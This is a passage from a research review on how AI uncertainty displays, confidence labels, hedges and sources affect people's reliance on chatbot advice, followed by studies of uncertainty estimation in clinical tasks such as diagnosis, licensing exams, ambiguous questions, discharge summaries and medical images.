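- R₀, the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better;
- R, the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the information in each case;
- Rᵐ, the best score that the ideal decision-maker could reach at the person's own reliance level;
- B, the person's actual score.

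Reliance loss, R − Rᵐ, is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. Discrimination loss, Rᵐ − B, is the loss from accepting its advice in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by R − R₀, the most that the person and the AI could gain by working together.

Suppose the user in the 100-case example has only an uncertainty score to tell the disagreements apart. Uncertainty is low in 20 of the 38 disagreements, and the model is right in 16 of these. In the other 18, the model is right in 8 and the user in 10. The ideal user accepts the model's answer in the first group and rejects it in the second, which gives 70 + 16 − 4 = 82 right answers. R is therefore 82, and R₀ is 80.

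| User | Advice accepted | Best score at that level | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 19 of 38 | 81.4 | 75 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| General warning | 9 of 38 | 75.4 | 73 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Separating cue | 15 of 38 | 79 | 79 | 3 | 0 |

The first user accepts advice in 19 cases, close to the ideal of 20, but they are the wrong cases. The general warning reduces that problem but creates a larger one, because the user now rejects too much. The third user's results are consistent with accepting only 15 low-uncertainty answers. This user would do better by also accepting the remaining five.

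Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same user. The first user scores below the model alone, which suggests under-reliance, but also adopts seven wrong answers, which suggests over-reliance. The definition also counts every mistake equally, whether the two answers were almost equally likely to be right or one was much more likely.

They applied their method to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI of similar accuracy. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not clearly improve their performance. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants accepted too many of the AI's answers, but found that this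 reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting advice in the wrong cases.

The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain. The main calculation assumed an ideal decision-maker who in effect knew which answer was right in every observed case, which no real person could. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases to avoid this, but part of the loss may still be impossible for any user to recover.

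In another reanalysed experiment, by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Those who were told the AI's accuracy had similar reliance loss to those who saw the words that influenced it highlighted, but less discrimination loss. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little from the participants' answers.

In a later experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented the advice. But the effect on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement therefore seems to have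 come from greater acceptance of advice in general, like the gain from 70 to 75 in the example.

### When calibrated confidence misleads a rational user

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that displaying a calibrated score can fail to solve the discrimination problem even if the user is rational. The proof covers yes-or-no decisions in which the user first forms a confidence h that the answer is "yes" and then sees the model's confidence b. It assumes that a rational user who would say "yes" at certain values of h and b would also say "yes" if either value were higher.

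The following example has 100 cases in each cell. The numbers show how many of them have "yes" as the right answer.

| User's own confidence in "yes" | Model shows 40% | Model shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 80 |
| High | 70 | 40 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since "yes" is right in 80 of the 200 cases where it shows 40% and in 120 of the 200 where it shows 60%. The user's confidence is also informative, because "yes" is right more often when the user is confident (110 of 200) than when the user is not (90 of 200). But when the user is confident and the model shows 60%, "yes" is usually wrong. This could happen if the same misleading clue raised both the user's confidence and the model's estimate.

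The best policy is to say "yes" only in the cells with 80 and 70, which gives the right answer in 75% of cases. A rational user who says "yes" in those cells must also say "yes" when both confidences are high, and so can be right in at most 70% of cases. To do better, the user would have to trust the model less when it is more confident, which few people would think of doing.

The failure cannot occur if the model's confidence is aligned with the user's. Perfect human-alignment means that whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

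P(yes | h, b) ≤ P(yes | h′, b′).

One way to achieve this is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the model's score separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, users with high confidence would see 70% where they now see 40%, and 40% where they now see 60%. The best policy would then be to say "yes" when the score is above 50%. The system has to ask for the user's confidence before it shows a score, and the developer needs enough labelled cases at every confidence level.

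Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined existing data from 471 people who judged paintings, sarcasm, city photographs and incomes with AI advice. Participants moved towards "yes" as the model's confidence rose, as the theory assumes. The city photographs, where alignment was best, were the only task in which participants' final judgments distinguished "yes" cases from "no" cases better than the model alone did. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the researchers advised caution and called for an experiment that varied alignment within a single task.

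*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 participants. They saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers changed which cards each group saw to vary how well the AI's confidence aligned with participants' own. When participants first made the worse guess, they switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the third.

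That result came from changing the participants' own evidence, which developers normally cannot do. In a more practical test, a fourth group had the same biased cards as the worst-aligned group but received multicalibrated AI scores. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but the rate of best final guesses rose by only about two percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess was already the best one and weak otherwise. Alignment seems to matter, but the only remedy tested so far has had a small effect.

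Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to trust a model. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that when alignment is perfect, the best policy is a single threshold on the model's confidence for each level of the user's confidence. With 4 levels of user confidence and 13 model scores, a user would have to learn 4 thresholds instead of the best choice for each of 52 combinations. In simulations on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, learning algorithms that used this structure did better than one that did not, except on the income task, where alignment was worst.

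The learners were algorithms that received the right answer after every decision. Chatbot users often don't get this feedback, so they may learn more slowly or draw the wrong lesson. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes three ways behaviour can change with use. People may check less and less (automation bias), begin to ignore warnings (alert fatigue), or gradually learn when the advice is reliable. An RAIR or RSR measured in a single session may therefore not hold after months of use. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials in the review took such changes into account.

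## Experiments with general users who see uncertainty

Uncertainty can apply to a chatbot's whole reply, one step of its argument or a single word. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, published in June 2026, reports an experiment on how showing uncertainty at different levels of detail affects users. The 192 participants were Americans recruited online, nearly all with a university degree and none with a medical job. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Before answering each one, they read a reply that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Four of the replies were wrong. Participants could open the links in a reply or run a web search from the same page.

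### Scores for words, arguments and whole replies

The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw only the reply. The second saw its words shaded red, with darker shading for greater uncertainty. The uncertainty of a word was

u = 1 − exp(average log-probability of the word's tokens).

If a word consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average log-probability is −0.51 and u is 0.40. Participants could point at a word to see its exact score and set a threshold so that only the more uncertain words stayed shaded.

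The third group saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole reply. The fourth saw a diagram of the main claim with arguments for and against it, each with its own score. Only the shading used token probabilities. For the bar and the diagram, the researchers prompted the model for a numerical uncertainty score, and they adjusted the diagram's scores with a published calibration method. The experiment compares three combinations of format and signal, so a difference between groups could come from either the format or the signal.

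| Display | Right replies accepted | Wrong replies accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |
| Diagram of arguments | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| One score for the reply | 77% | 55% | 62% |

Shading raised overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, a statistically significant difference. The other two displays had no significant effect on agreement. With shading, participants accepted about six percentage points more of both the right and the wrong replies. Half the replies were wrong, so the two changes cancelled out and accuracy stayed about the same.

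If 90% of the model's replies had been right, the same shifts would have raised participants' accuracy by nearly five points (0.9 × 5.9 − 0.1 × 5.6) without making them any better at finding errors. An experiment that reports only accuracy can therefore make the same display look helpful or harmful, depending on how many wrong answers the researchers include.

None of the displays changed accuracy significantly, but the experiment could easily have missed a gain of five percentage points, which would be useful in practice. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a doubling of the odds, which for accuracy would mean a rise from 66% to about 79%.

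Two of the three uncertainty displays lowered participants' confidence in their own final answers. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 4.25 without uncertainty information, 4.09 with one score for the reply and 3.96 with the diagram. Shading did not lower it significantly. Participants' confidence in the model's answers was about the same in all four groups.

Participants who saw the diagram also checked outside sources less. They opened a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without uncertainty information. They may have treated the scores for and against the claim as a check. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarized the key information.

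Some of the searches that participants with the diagram skipped were probably unnecessary. These participants searched on 34% of the questions where the model was wrong and 16% of those where it was right, whereas the group without uncertainty information showed no significant difference. The diagram group's accuracy was also close to that of the group that checked more. Checking did not guarantee correct answers. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident but got only half the answers right, no better than guessing.

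### Why highlighting can raise or lower reliance

As described earlier, a model's uncertainty is near zero at most steps and spikes at a few, so even a wrong reply may have little red shading. A reader could reasonably infer from the unshaded words that most of the reply is sound. This would explain why shading increased agreement with both right and wrong replies, although the experiment did not test the explanation.

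Raw probabilities can also be so high that users see almost no variation. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured GPT-4.1's probabilities in a puzzle that the model solved by following a partner's instructions. The model placed the right piece 53% of the time, yet its token probabilities averaged 0.97. When the researchers elicited its belief separately, the average was 0.55. The two signals ranked right placements above wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.65, but the calibration error was 0.44 for the token probabilities and 0.15 for the elicited beliefs.

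A user shown the raw probabilities would see near-certainty almost every time, and the differences that carry what little ranking information they contain would be too small to notice. Recalibration can spread such scores out without changing their order, but here it required a temperature of 16.5. The shading experiment used uncorrected token probabilities, so its result is stronger evidence about a display developers could easily build today than about shading based on a recalibrated score.

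Participants were divided about the shading. Some described it as an "attention guide" that showed them where to check, and others as "visual noise".

In another experiment, summarized by Warren and colleagues, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) reported that highlighting uncertain parts of a model's output made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones. The general warning in the earlier 100-case example similarly prevented both harmful and helpful changes. The effect went in opposite directions in the two experiments, but in each one people's acceptance of right and wrong answers rose or fell together.

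The amount of highlighting may explain the disagreement. Readers could feel reassured about the rest of the text when only a few words are marked, but distrust all of it when many are. One participant in the shading experiment wanted to double-check when there were many red words. The task probably matters too, since a single marked word may decide the answer to a yes-or-no medical question or be irrelevant to it.

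Highlighting may work better if it marks what the user will have to change. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2025) compared highlighting code by token probability with highlighting the code that programmers were predicted to edit. According to Warren and colleagues, the edit-based highlights helped programmers finish faster, and programmers preferred them.

In code, as in prose, a low token probability may reflect only a choice of wording. A model naming a variable may divide its probability among `total`, `sum` and `result`, all of which would work. A call to a nonexistent function, meanwhile, would go unmarked if the model was confident in it. Predicting edits avoids the first problem because it concerns the user's next action instead of the model's choice of words. However, it requires a record of what programmers changed, and ordinary chatbot answers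 seldom produce one.

### Confidence labels unrelated to the answer

In many experiments, the researchers write the confidence signal themselves and assign it at random instead of using a model's uncertainty. These experiments show how people respond to a label, but they cannot show whether an accurate label would help them.

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly. They published it in October 2026. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot's reply, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dosage of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong medical reply gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

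One group saw no indicator. Others saw a label for high or low confidence, the same information in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording. Participants then rated the reply's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. They did not have to act on the reply, so the experiment did not measure whether they accepted right or wrong advice.

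Replies marked as high confidence received an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and those marked as low confidence received 3.62. Correct replies were also rated only about 0.15 points higher than incorrect ones. The absence of interactions suggests that the labels affected ratings of correct and incorrect replies similarly.

That was to be expected, because the labels carried no information about correctness. Suppose a high-confidence label raises people's acceptance by d compared with a low-confidence one. If the system gives the high label to a share H of right answers and a share W of wrong answers, the labels widen the gap between accepting right and wrong answers by

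d × (H − W).

If labels are assigned at random, H equals W and the product is zero, however strongly people respond. The detector in the earlier example, with 80% sensitivity and specificity, would have H = 0.8 and W = 0.2, a difference of 0.6. Given the 0.15-point effect that Warren and colleagues measured, it would widen the gap in accuracy ratings by only 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09 points on a five-point scale. Even a perfect detector would widen it by only 0.15 points.

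The formula separates two reasons a display may fail, which need different remedies. If H and W are nearly equal, the developer needs a better signal. If d is close to zero, the signal may be good, but people do not notice it, do not understand it or see no reason to use it. The formula assumes that people respond equally to labels on right and wrong answers, which is less likely for experts, who have knowledge of their own.

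The small effect in the screenshot experiment probably understates what a label could do. Participants saw one reply about a problem that wasn't theirs and had no decision to make. Users deciding whether to act on an answer or check it have more reason to attend to a warning.

Once participants learned whether the reply was right, the type of indicator no longer had a measurable effect on trust or on their overall impression of the chatbot, while the reply's correctness had a very large effect. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when a reply with a confidence indicator turned out to be right and fell by 1.42 when it turned out to be wrong. It makes sense that the indicators stopped mattering, because a label about the chance of an error adds little once the user knows whether there is one. The result does not show that indicators are useless before then, when users need them.

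Trust fell further among people who had seen high-confidence labels (by 0.57 points on average, compared with 0.41 for low-confidence labels). Warren and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer cautious indicators. However, high-confidence labels generally led to better first impressions, so trust may have fallen further partly because it started higher. Cautious indicators also produce more false alarms.

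Before the reveal, participants trusted the chatbot most when it showed a verbal label and least when it showed a percentage, though the difference was small. By contrast, most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed had said they preferred percentages. More trust is a benefit only when the reply is right, so it is unclear whether higher or lower trust is the better result.

### The wording of a hedge

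Hedges written into the reply can have stronger effects than a label beside it, but the effects depend on the wording. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) varied how a fictional search engine based on a language model expressed uncertainty, and had 404 people answer medical questions with or without its replies. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* reports as the main finding that a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

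The two phrases express about the same degree of doubt. If they still change people's decisions by different amounts, a developer who converts internal scores into hedges has to test the wording of the hedges as well as the scores. In the formula above, d is smaller for the impersonal phrase even when the model uses both phrases on the same answers.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that first-person hedges lowered people's confidence in a model's answers, so there is reasonable evidence that users notice such wording. In both studies, however, researchers decided when the hedge appeared, and neither tested users working with a model whose hedges followed its internal uncertainty from one question to the next.

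### Explanations, sources and visible contradictions

Users don't have to depend on a confidence score if the reply contains evidence they can judge. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants looked for sources to check the details and became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself. One said they trusted it less because it answered simple questions inconsistently.

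The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult questions using replies from a fictional model called Theta. The replies came from ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine that answers with a language model. Every participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without clickable sources.

| What the reply contained | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
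|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Higher | Higher |
| Sources | Higher, but less so than with an explanation | Lower |
| An explanation that contradicted itself | Not tested | Lower than with a consistent explanation or none |

Sources were the only feature in this experiment that both increased reliance on correct answers and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. They provide information from outside the model, which can expose errors even when the model is confident. But users have to open the sources to benefit from them, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues note that people rarely clicked on the links in the earlier experiment on hedging. In the medical experiment with the diagram, showing uncertainty made participants click even less often. Developers who add an uncertainty display to a chatbot with sources therefore need to check that it does not discourage people from using the sources.

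Contradictions show users the kind of disagreement that semantic entropy measures, including what the disagreement is about, which a score leaves out. It is unclear how far the experimental result generalizes, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these arose naturally rather than being assigned at random. Something else about those three questions could have made people doubt the answers.

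An explanation can also describe why the system is uncertain. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, some participants who saw the sources of a system's uncertainty said they used them to "judge when to trust the system less". This would be appropriate reliance, but participants' ratings of their own reliance matched their behaviour only moderately, so these statements are weak evidence that they relied on the system appropriately.

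### AI answers and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Most of these experiments required people to give an answer. Outside the laboratory, a user who sees a warning can also decide that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found in five experiments with 3,132 participants that an AI answer makes this much less likely.

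Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so the model's answers were nearly always wrong. In one experiment they replaced the live model with incorrect answers prepared in advance. None of the experiments included an uncertainty display.

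The table shows how often participants declined to answer. In the experiments with money, a right answer earned $0.10, a wrong one cost $0.10, and "I don't know" earned nothing.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prepared advice on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
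| 3: money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, no money | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, money | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, the share of correct answers was 28% among participants without AI and 10% among those with it. Participants with AI also answered more questions, and their average confidence was 76, compared with 30 for those without it.

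Because the gains and losses were equal, answering paid only if the chance of being right was above 50%. Average confidence in the group with both money and AI was 73.5. If this is read as a probability, participants were sensible to answer given what they believed, and their mistake was being too confident. A warning would therefore have to lower their confidence in the advice, and reminding them that a wrong answer loses money may not be enough.

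Financial incentives led participants to ask for advice less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in the second experiment) and raised their accuracy with AI from 10% to 17%. When the researchers repeated the payment rules before every question in the third experiment, people with AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%. This was still far below the 41% rate among participants with the same incentive and no AI.

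The film questions are a stress test and do not represent ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried them on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three models failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Accepting advice without much thought does less harm when the advice is usually right.

The experiments are relevant to the choice between hedging an answer and withholding it. Users still see a hedged answer, and seeing any answer seems to make people less likely to say "I don't know". Withholding the answer puts users in the position of the groups without AI, who declined to answer more often and were right more often on these questions. On questions where the model is usually right, however, withholding would deprive users of good advice, as the earlier calculations on abstention showed. An experiment that gave people the same wrong answers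 with and without a hedge, and allowed them to decline, would show how much a hedge restores their willingness to do so.

### Feedback and training

Telling people that an assistant is unreliable has a clearer effect than most uncertainty displays. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured how far an assistant's wrong suggestions persuaded people. Static hints had an average effect of 20 percentage points when participants received no feedback on the assistant's accuracy. In one experiment, the interface told participants that the assistant was unreliable, and the effect of hints was 9 points. Conversations were more persuasive than hints even with that feedback, with an effect of 24 points.

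Lower reliance was right here because the assistant was consistently wrong. If the assistant were usually right, an equally large drop would lead people to reject much good advice. The participants also received feedback from an authoritative source, which chatbot users often lack. They had no financial incentive to be accurate, and Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that such an incentive would have made them somewhat less willing to follow the assistant.

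Another possibility is to teach users to judge their own ability, since whether they should override the model depends on their chance of being right as well as the model's. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) examined a tutorial of this kind that He and colleagues introduced in 2023. Among people who had misjudged their own performance, the average self-assessment error fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But the tutorial did not measurably change how often participants reached the right answer when the AI misled them (estimated effect −0.014, 95% interval −0.089 to 0.060).

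People can therefore learn how often they are wrong without learning which of their answers are wrong. Similarly, a model can be well calibrated but unable to identify its errors. Someone who realizes that they get only half of such questions right may reasonably trust the AI more, including on questions where it is misleading.

Better-calibrated AI scores do not necessarily make people better calibrated. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants judged images of cells with one of three kinds of AI advice. With the AI's original probabilities, which were less well calibrated than the recalibrated ones, participants' own calibration error fell from 0.063 in the first phase to 0.041 in the third. Their error did not clearly change with recalibrated probabilities (0.062 to 0.068) or with categorical advice (0.067 in both phases). This is one experiment with images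 rather than chatbot answers, but it suggests that the best score for informing a single decision may not be the best one for training people to make decisions.

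## Internal uncertainty in clinical tasks

Most experiments on uncertainty estimates avoid ambiguous questions, but clinical questions are often ambiguous or incomplete. Someone who asks "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" may not mention a stomach ulcer, so the safe answer depends on information the model doesn't have. Even with a full history, two good doctors may disagree about whether to admit a patient, so a model whose sampled answers disagree on this has not necessarily made a mistake.

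The harms of errors also vary from case to case. The earlier rule for choosing a threshold treated all missed errors as equally harmful, but overlooking sepsis is far worse than misstating the dose of a vitamin. One threshold for both will flag too few answers about sepsis or too many about vitamins. Clinical notes are also long, and a single wrong number on an otherwise accurate page can injure a patient. An estimate that works on one clinical task therefore needs to be tested separately on any other.

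### The probability of a word and the probability of a disease

Doctors start a diagnosis from a pre-test probability, the chance that the patient has a disease before the result of a diagnostic test is known. This is the share of patients with the same findings who have the disease. When a language model is asked "Does the patient have sepsis? A. Yes, B. No", the probability of "A" is the model's estimate of how likely "A" is to come next in the text. Training a model to predict text does not fit this estimate to patient outcomes, so it can't be assumed to equal the pre-test probability.

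In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) compared two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B, with XGBoost using the records of 660 hospital patients. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, arrhythmia in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. The researchers gave the language models each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results in a text template. They trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on the original numbers.

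The token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.499, no better than chance. The percentages the models gave when asked had an AUROC of 0.509. The token probabilities barely varied between patients, ranging only from 0.323 to 0.337.

These probabilities could still look well calibrated, like the constant score in the earlier example. For sepsis, the token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.07 with both models, slightly better than XGBoost's 0.09, because a third is not far from the true rate of 43%. For heart failure, which only 11% of the patients had, the error was 0.21 with Mistral and 0.25 with Llama.

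An XGBoost classifier trained on the models' hidden states did much better and came close to the baseline for sepsis. The classifier learned the missing link between findings and diagnoses during training, so the result shows that the hidden states preserved much of the information in the laboratory values, but not that the models had estimated the risk. The classifier was also sensitive to small changes in the text. Adding the patient's ethnicity lowered its AUROC for sepsis from 0.71 to 0.64 with Mistral's hidden states.

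Token probabilities can work on examinations but fail here because the uncertainty has a different source. An exam question usually gives enough information to determine the answer, so a low probability points to a gap in the model's knowledge. Laboratory values often don't give even an expert enough information to tell whether a patient has sepsis. Newer models may estimate such risks better than these two, but finding out requires comparing their estimates with patients' actual diagnoses.

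### Examination questions

Bentegeac and colleagues tested nine models on licensing questions and found that, for all nine, the probability of the answer letter indicated more reliably than stated confidence whether an answer was right. The models typically stated a confidence above 80 out of 100, in multiples of five, whether they were right or wrong. The researchers also found the probability threshold that best separated each model's right answers from its wrong ones. The table shows how often answers above and below that threshold were right.

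| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right above threshold | Right below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |

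At these rates, GPT-4o would get about 110 of 1,000 answers wrong, and 283 answers would fall below the threshold. Someone who checked those 283 would find about 96 of the errors, compared with about 31 if they checked the same number at random. About 14 errors would remain among the 717 unchecked answers.

GPT-4o's threshold was 100% after rounding, so a display in whole percentages would hide the difference between many doubtful answers and safe ones. The researchers also chose and tested each threshold on the same questions, which makes the reported figures somewhat optimistic.

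The signal was about as good on questions about clinical knowledge as on questions about basic science. It was weaker for small models in another language, with an AUROC of only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B on a licensing examination from mainland China. Using the probability of the entire reply instead of the answer letter lowered AUROC from 0.84 to 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B, probably because most of the reply was a fixed template.

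### Questions that leave out something important

A model with accurate medical knowledge can still give bad advice if the question omits a detail that would change the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, built a detector that estimates whether a question is ambiguous in this way, so the system can prompt the user for more information before the model answers.

The CV-MedBench benchmark pairs clear questions from three medical question sets with less clear versions written by a language model, such as GPT-4o. The model removed clinical details, replaced specific descriptions with vague ones or introduced mild contradictions. Human reviewers checked that the new versions kept the original topic, were ambiguous and read naturally, with agreement above 95%.

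The detector, AU-Probe, is a logistic regression on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, trained to distinguish clear questions from ambiguous ones. If its score is above 0.5, the system asks for clarification. In one example, a user asked how to treat a red, itchy rash, and the probe scored the question 0.82. The user then explained that the rash had appeared the day before, after they tried a new scented lotion, and that they had no swelling or fever. The score fell to 0.39, and the model answered.

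Across four open models and three question sets, AU-Probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to almost 1.00. Prompting the model for a score gave 0.44 to 0.83. Semantic entropy gave only 0.45 to 0.62, so the models' answers apparently varied about as much on clear questions as on vague ones. Disagreement between samples may therefore fail to reveal a missing detail, because a model can fill the gap with the same assumption every time.

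The near-perfect scores warrant some caution. A language model wrote all the ambiguous questions, and the probe could have learned to recognize that model's style. The probe also worked on question sets it was not trained on, but the ambiguous versions of those questions came from the same rewriting process. Unlike the probe, the baselines had no training on these labels. A test on vague questions from real patients would be more convincing.

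Liu and colleagues also tested whether clarification made the models' answers more accurate. Whenever the probe flagged an ambiguous question, they replaced it with the original clear version, as if the user had supplied every missing detail. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points. A Llama model adapted to medicine improved the most, from 56.4% to 73.9%.

Every question in this test was ambiguous, however, so the experiment did not penalize unnecessary requests for clarification. A system that asked for clarification every time would probably have done at least as well. Real patients may also not know the missing detail or may get it wrong, and the probe can't detect when a clear question rests on false information.

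### Unsupported facts in clinical summaries

Summaries of hospital notes pose almost the opposite problem. The model has plenty of information, but it is hard to find the few words in the summary that the notes do not support. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) presents a method that scores every token of a finished summary, whoever wrote it.

The study used two sets of 100 discharge summaries, one written by doctors and the other by language models. Each summary came with its source hospital record, and two medical experts had marked the facts that the record did not support. Unsupported tokens made up 7.3% of the doctors' summaries and 2.1% of the models' summaries. The models' summaries averaged about one unsupported passage each.

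The method runs a language model over the summary twice, once with the record in the prompt and once without it. At each position, it compares the probabilities that the model gives to the token actually in the summary:

log P(token | record, earlier text) − log P(token | earlier text).

If the record mentions the drug metoprolol, including the record might raise the probability of that name from 0.02 to 0.6, a difference of 3.4 in natural log probability. A drug that the record never mentions might have a probability of 0.02 with or without the record, a difference of 0.

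A classifier combines this comparison with hundreds of other measurements, including hidden states, attention and the probabilities of neighbouring tokens. The most consistently useful measurement was the change in "energy", −log Σ exp(z), where the z are the logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 10, so the energy retains information about the overall size of the logits that is lost in the probabilities.

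With one 8-billion-parameter medical model, the method reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the model-written summaries. Many of its flags would still be false alarms, however, because unsupported tokens are rare. Xiao and colleagues therefore relied on AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages the share of flags that are correct over all levels of sensitivity. Random scoring would give an AUPRC of about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the models'. The table compares Reverse Probing with the best of eight other methods for each model.

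| Model reading the summary | Doctors' summaries: best other method | Doctors' summaries: Reverse Probing | Models' summaries: best other method | Models' summaries: Reverse Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The advantage is large on summaries written by doctors, but it nearly disappears for the two largest models on summaries written by models, which are closer to what a hospital using AI would need to check. The researchers suggest that larger models are overconfident everywhere, which shrinks the differences the method relies on. The researchers also sampled a smaller share of the larger models' layers.

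Reverse Probing had an advantage in the comparison because it learned from the experts' labels, while most of the other methods used none. The test data were also small. With 20 summaries held out, the model-written set would contain only about 23 unsupported passages. An unsupported passage may still be true, since a doctor may mention something learned at the bedside that never entered the record.

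### Medical images

Developers could avoid collecting medical labels if a probe trained on ordinary data also worked in the clinic. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, tested this with five open vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Four of the nine confidence estimators they tested were probes trained on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs. The test questions were about radiology scans (SLAKE), pathology slides (PATH-VQA) and a wide mix of medical images (GMAI-MMBench).

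The researchers asked how many answers a hospital could accept without review if it tolerated errors in 20% of them. They used Learn-then-Test, a relative of the conformal methods described earlier. It tries many thresholds on labelled questions, computes a statistical upper bound on the error rate at each one, and keeps the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the tolerance. If no threshold qualifies, the hospital has to review every answer. The table shows AUROC and, in brackets, the share of answers accepted when all five models shared one threshold.

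| Estimator | SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench | PATH-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.66 (11.5%) | 0.63 (7.1%) | 0.65 (0%) |
| P(True) | 0.65 (9.9%) | 0.62 (0%) | 0.56 (0%) |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.63 (0%) | 0.58 (0%) | 0.58 (0%) |
| BICR, a probe that contrasts the real image with a blank one | 0.70 (6.0%) | 0.63 (2.1%) | 0.59 (0%) |

The probes trained on everyday images accepted fewer answers than the average token log-probability, which needs no training. BICR had the highest AUROC on SLAKE but accepted about half as many answers as the log-probability did. The number of accepted answers depends on the error rate among the most confident ones, while AUROC averages over all confidence levels.

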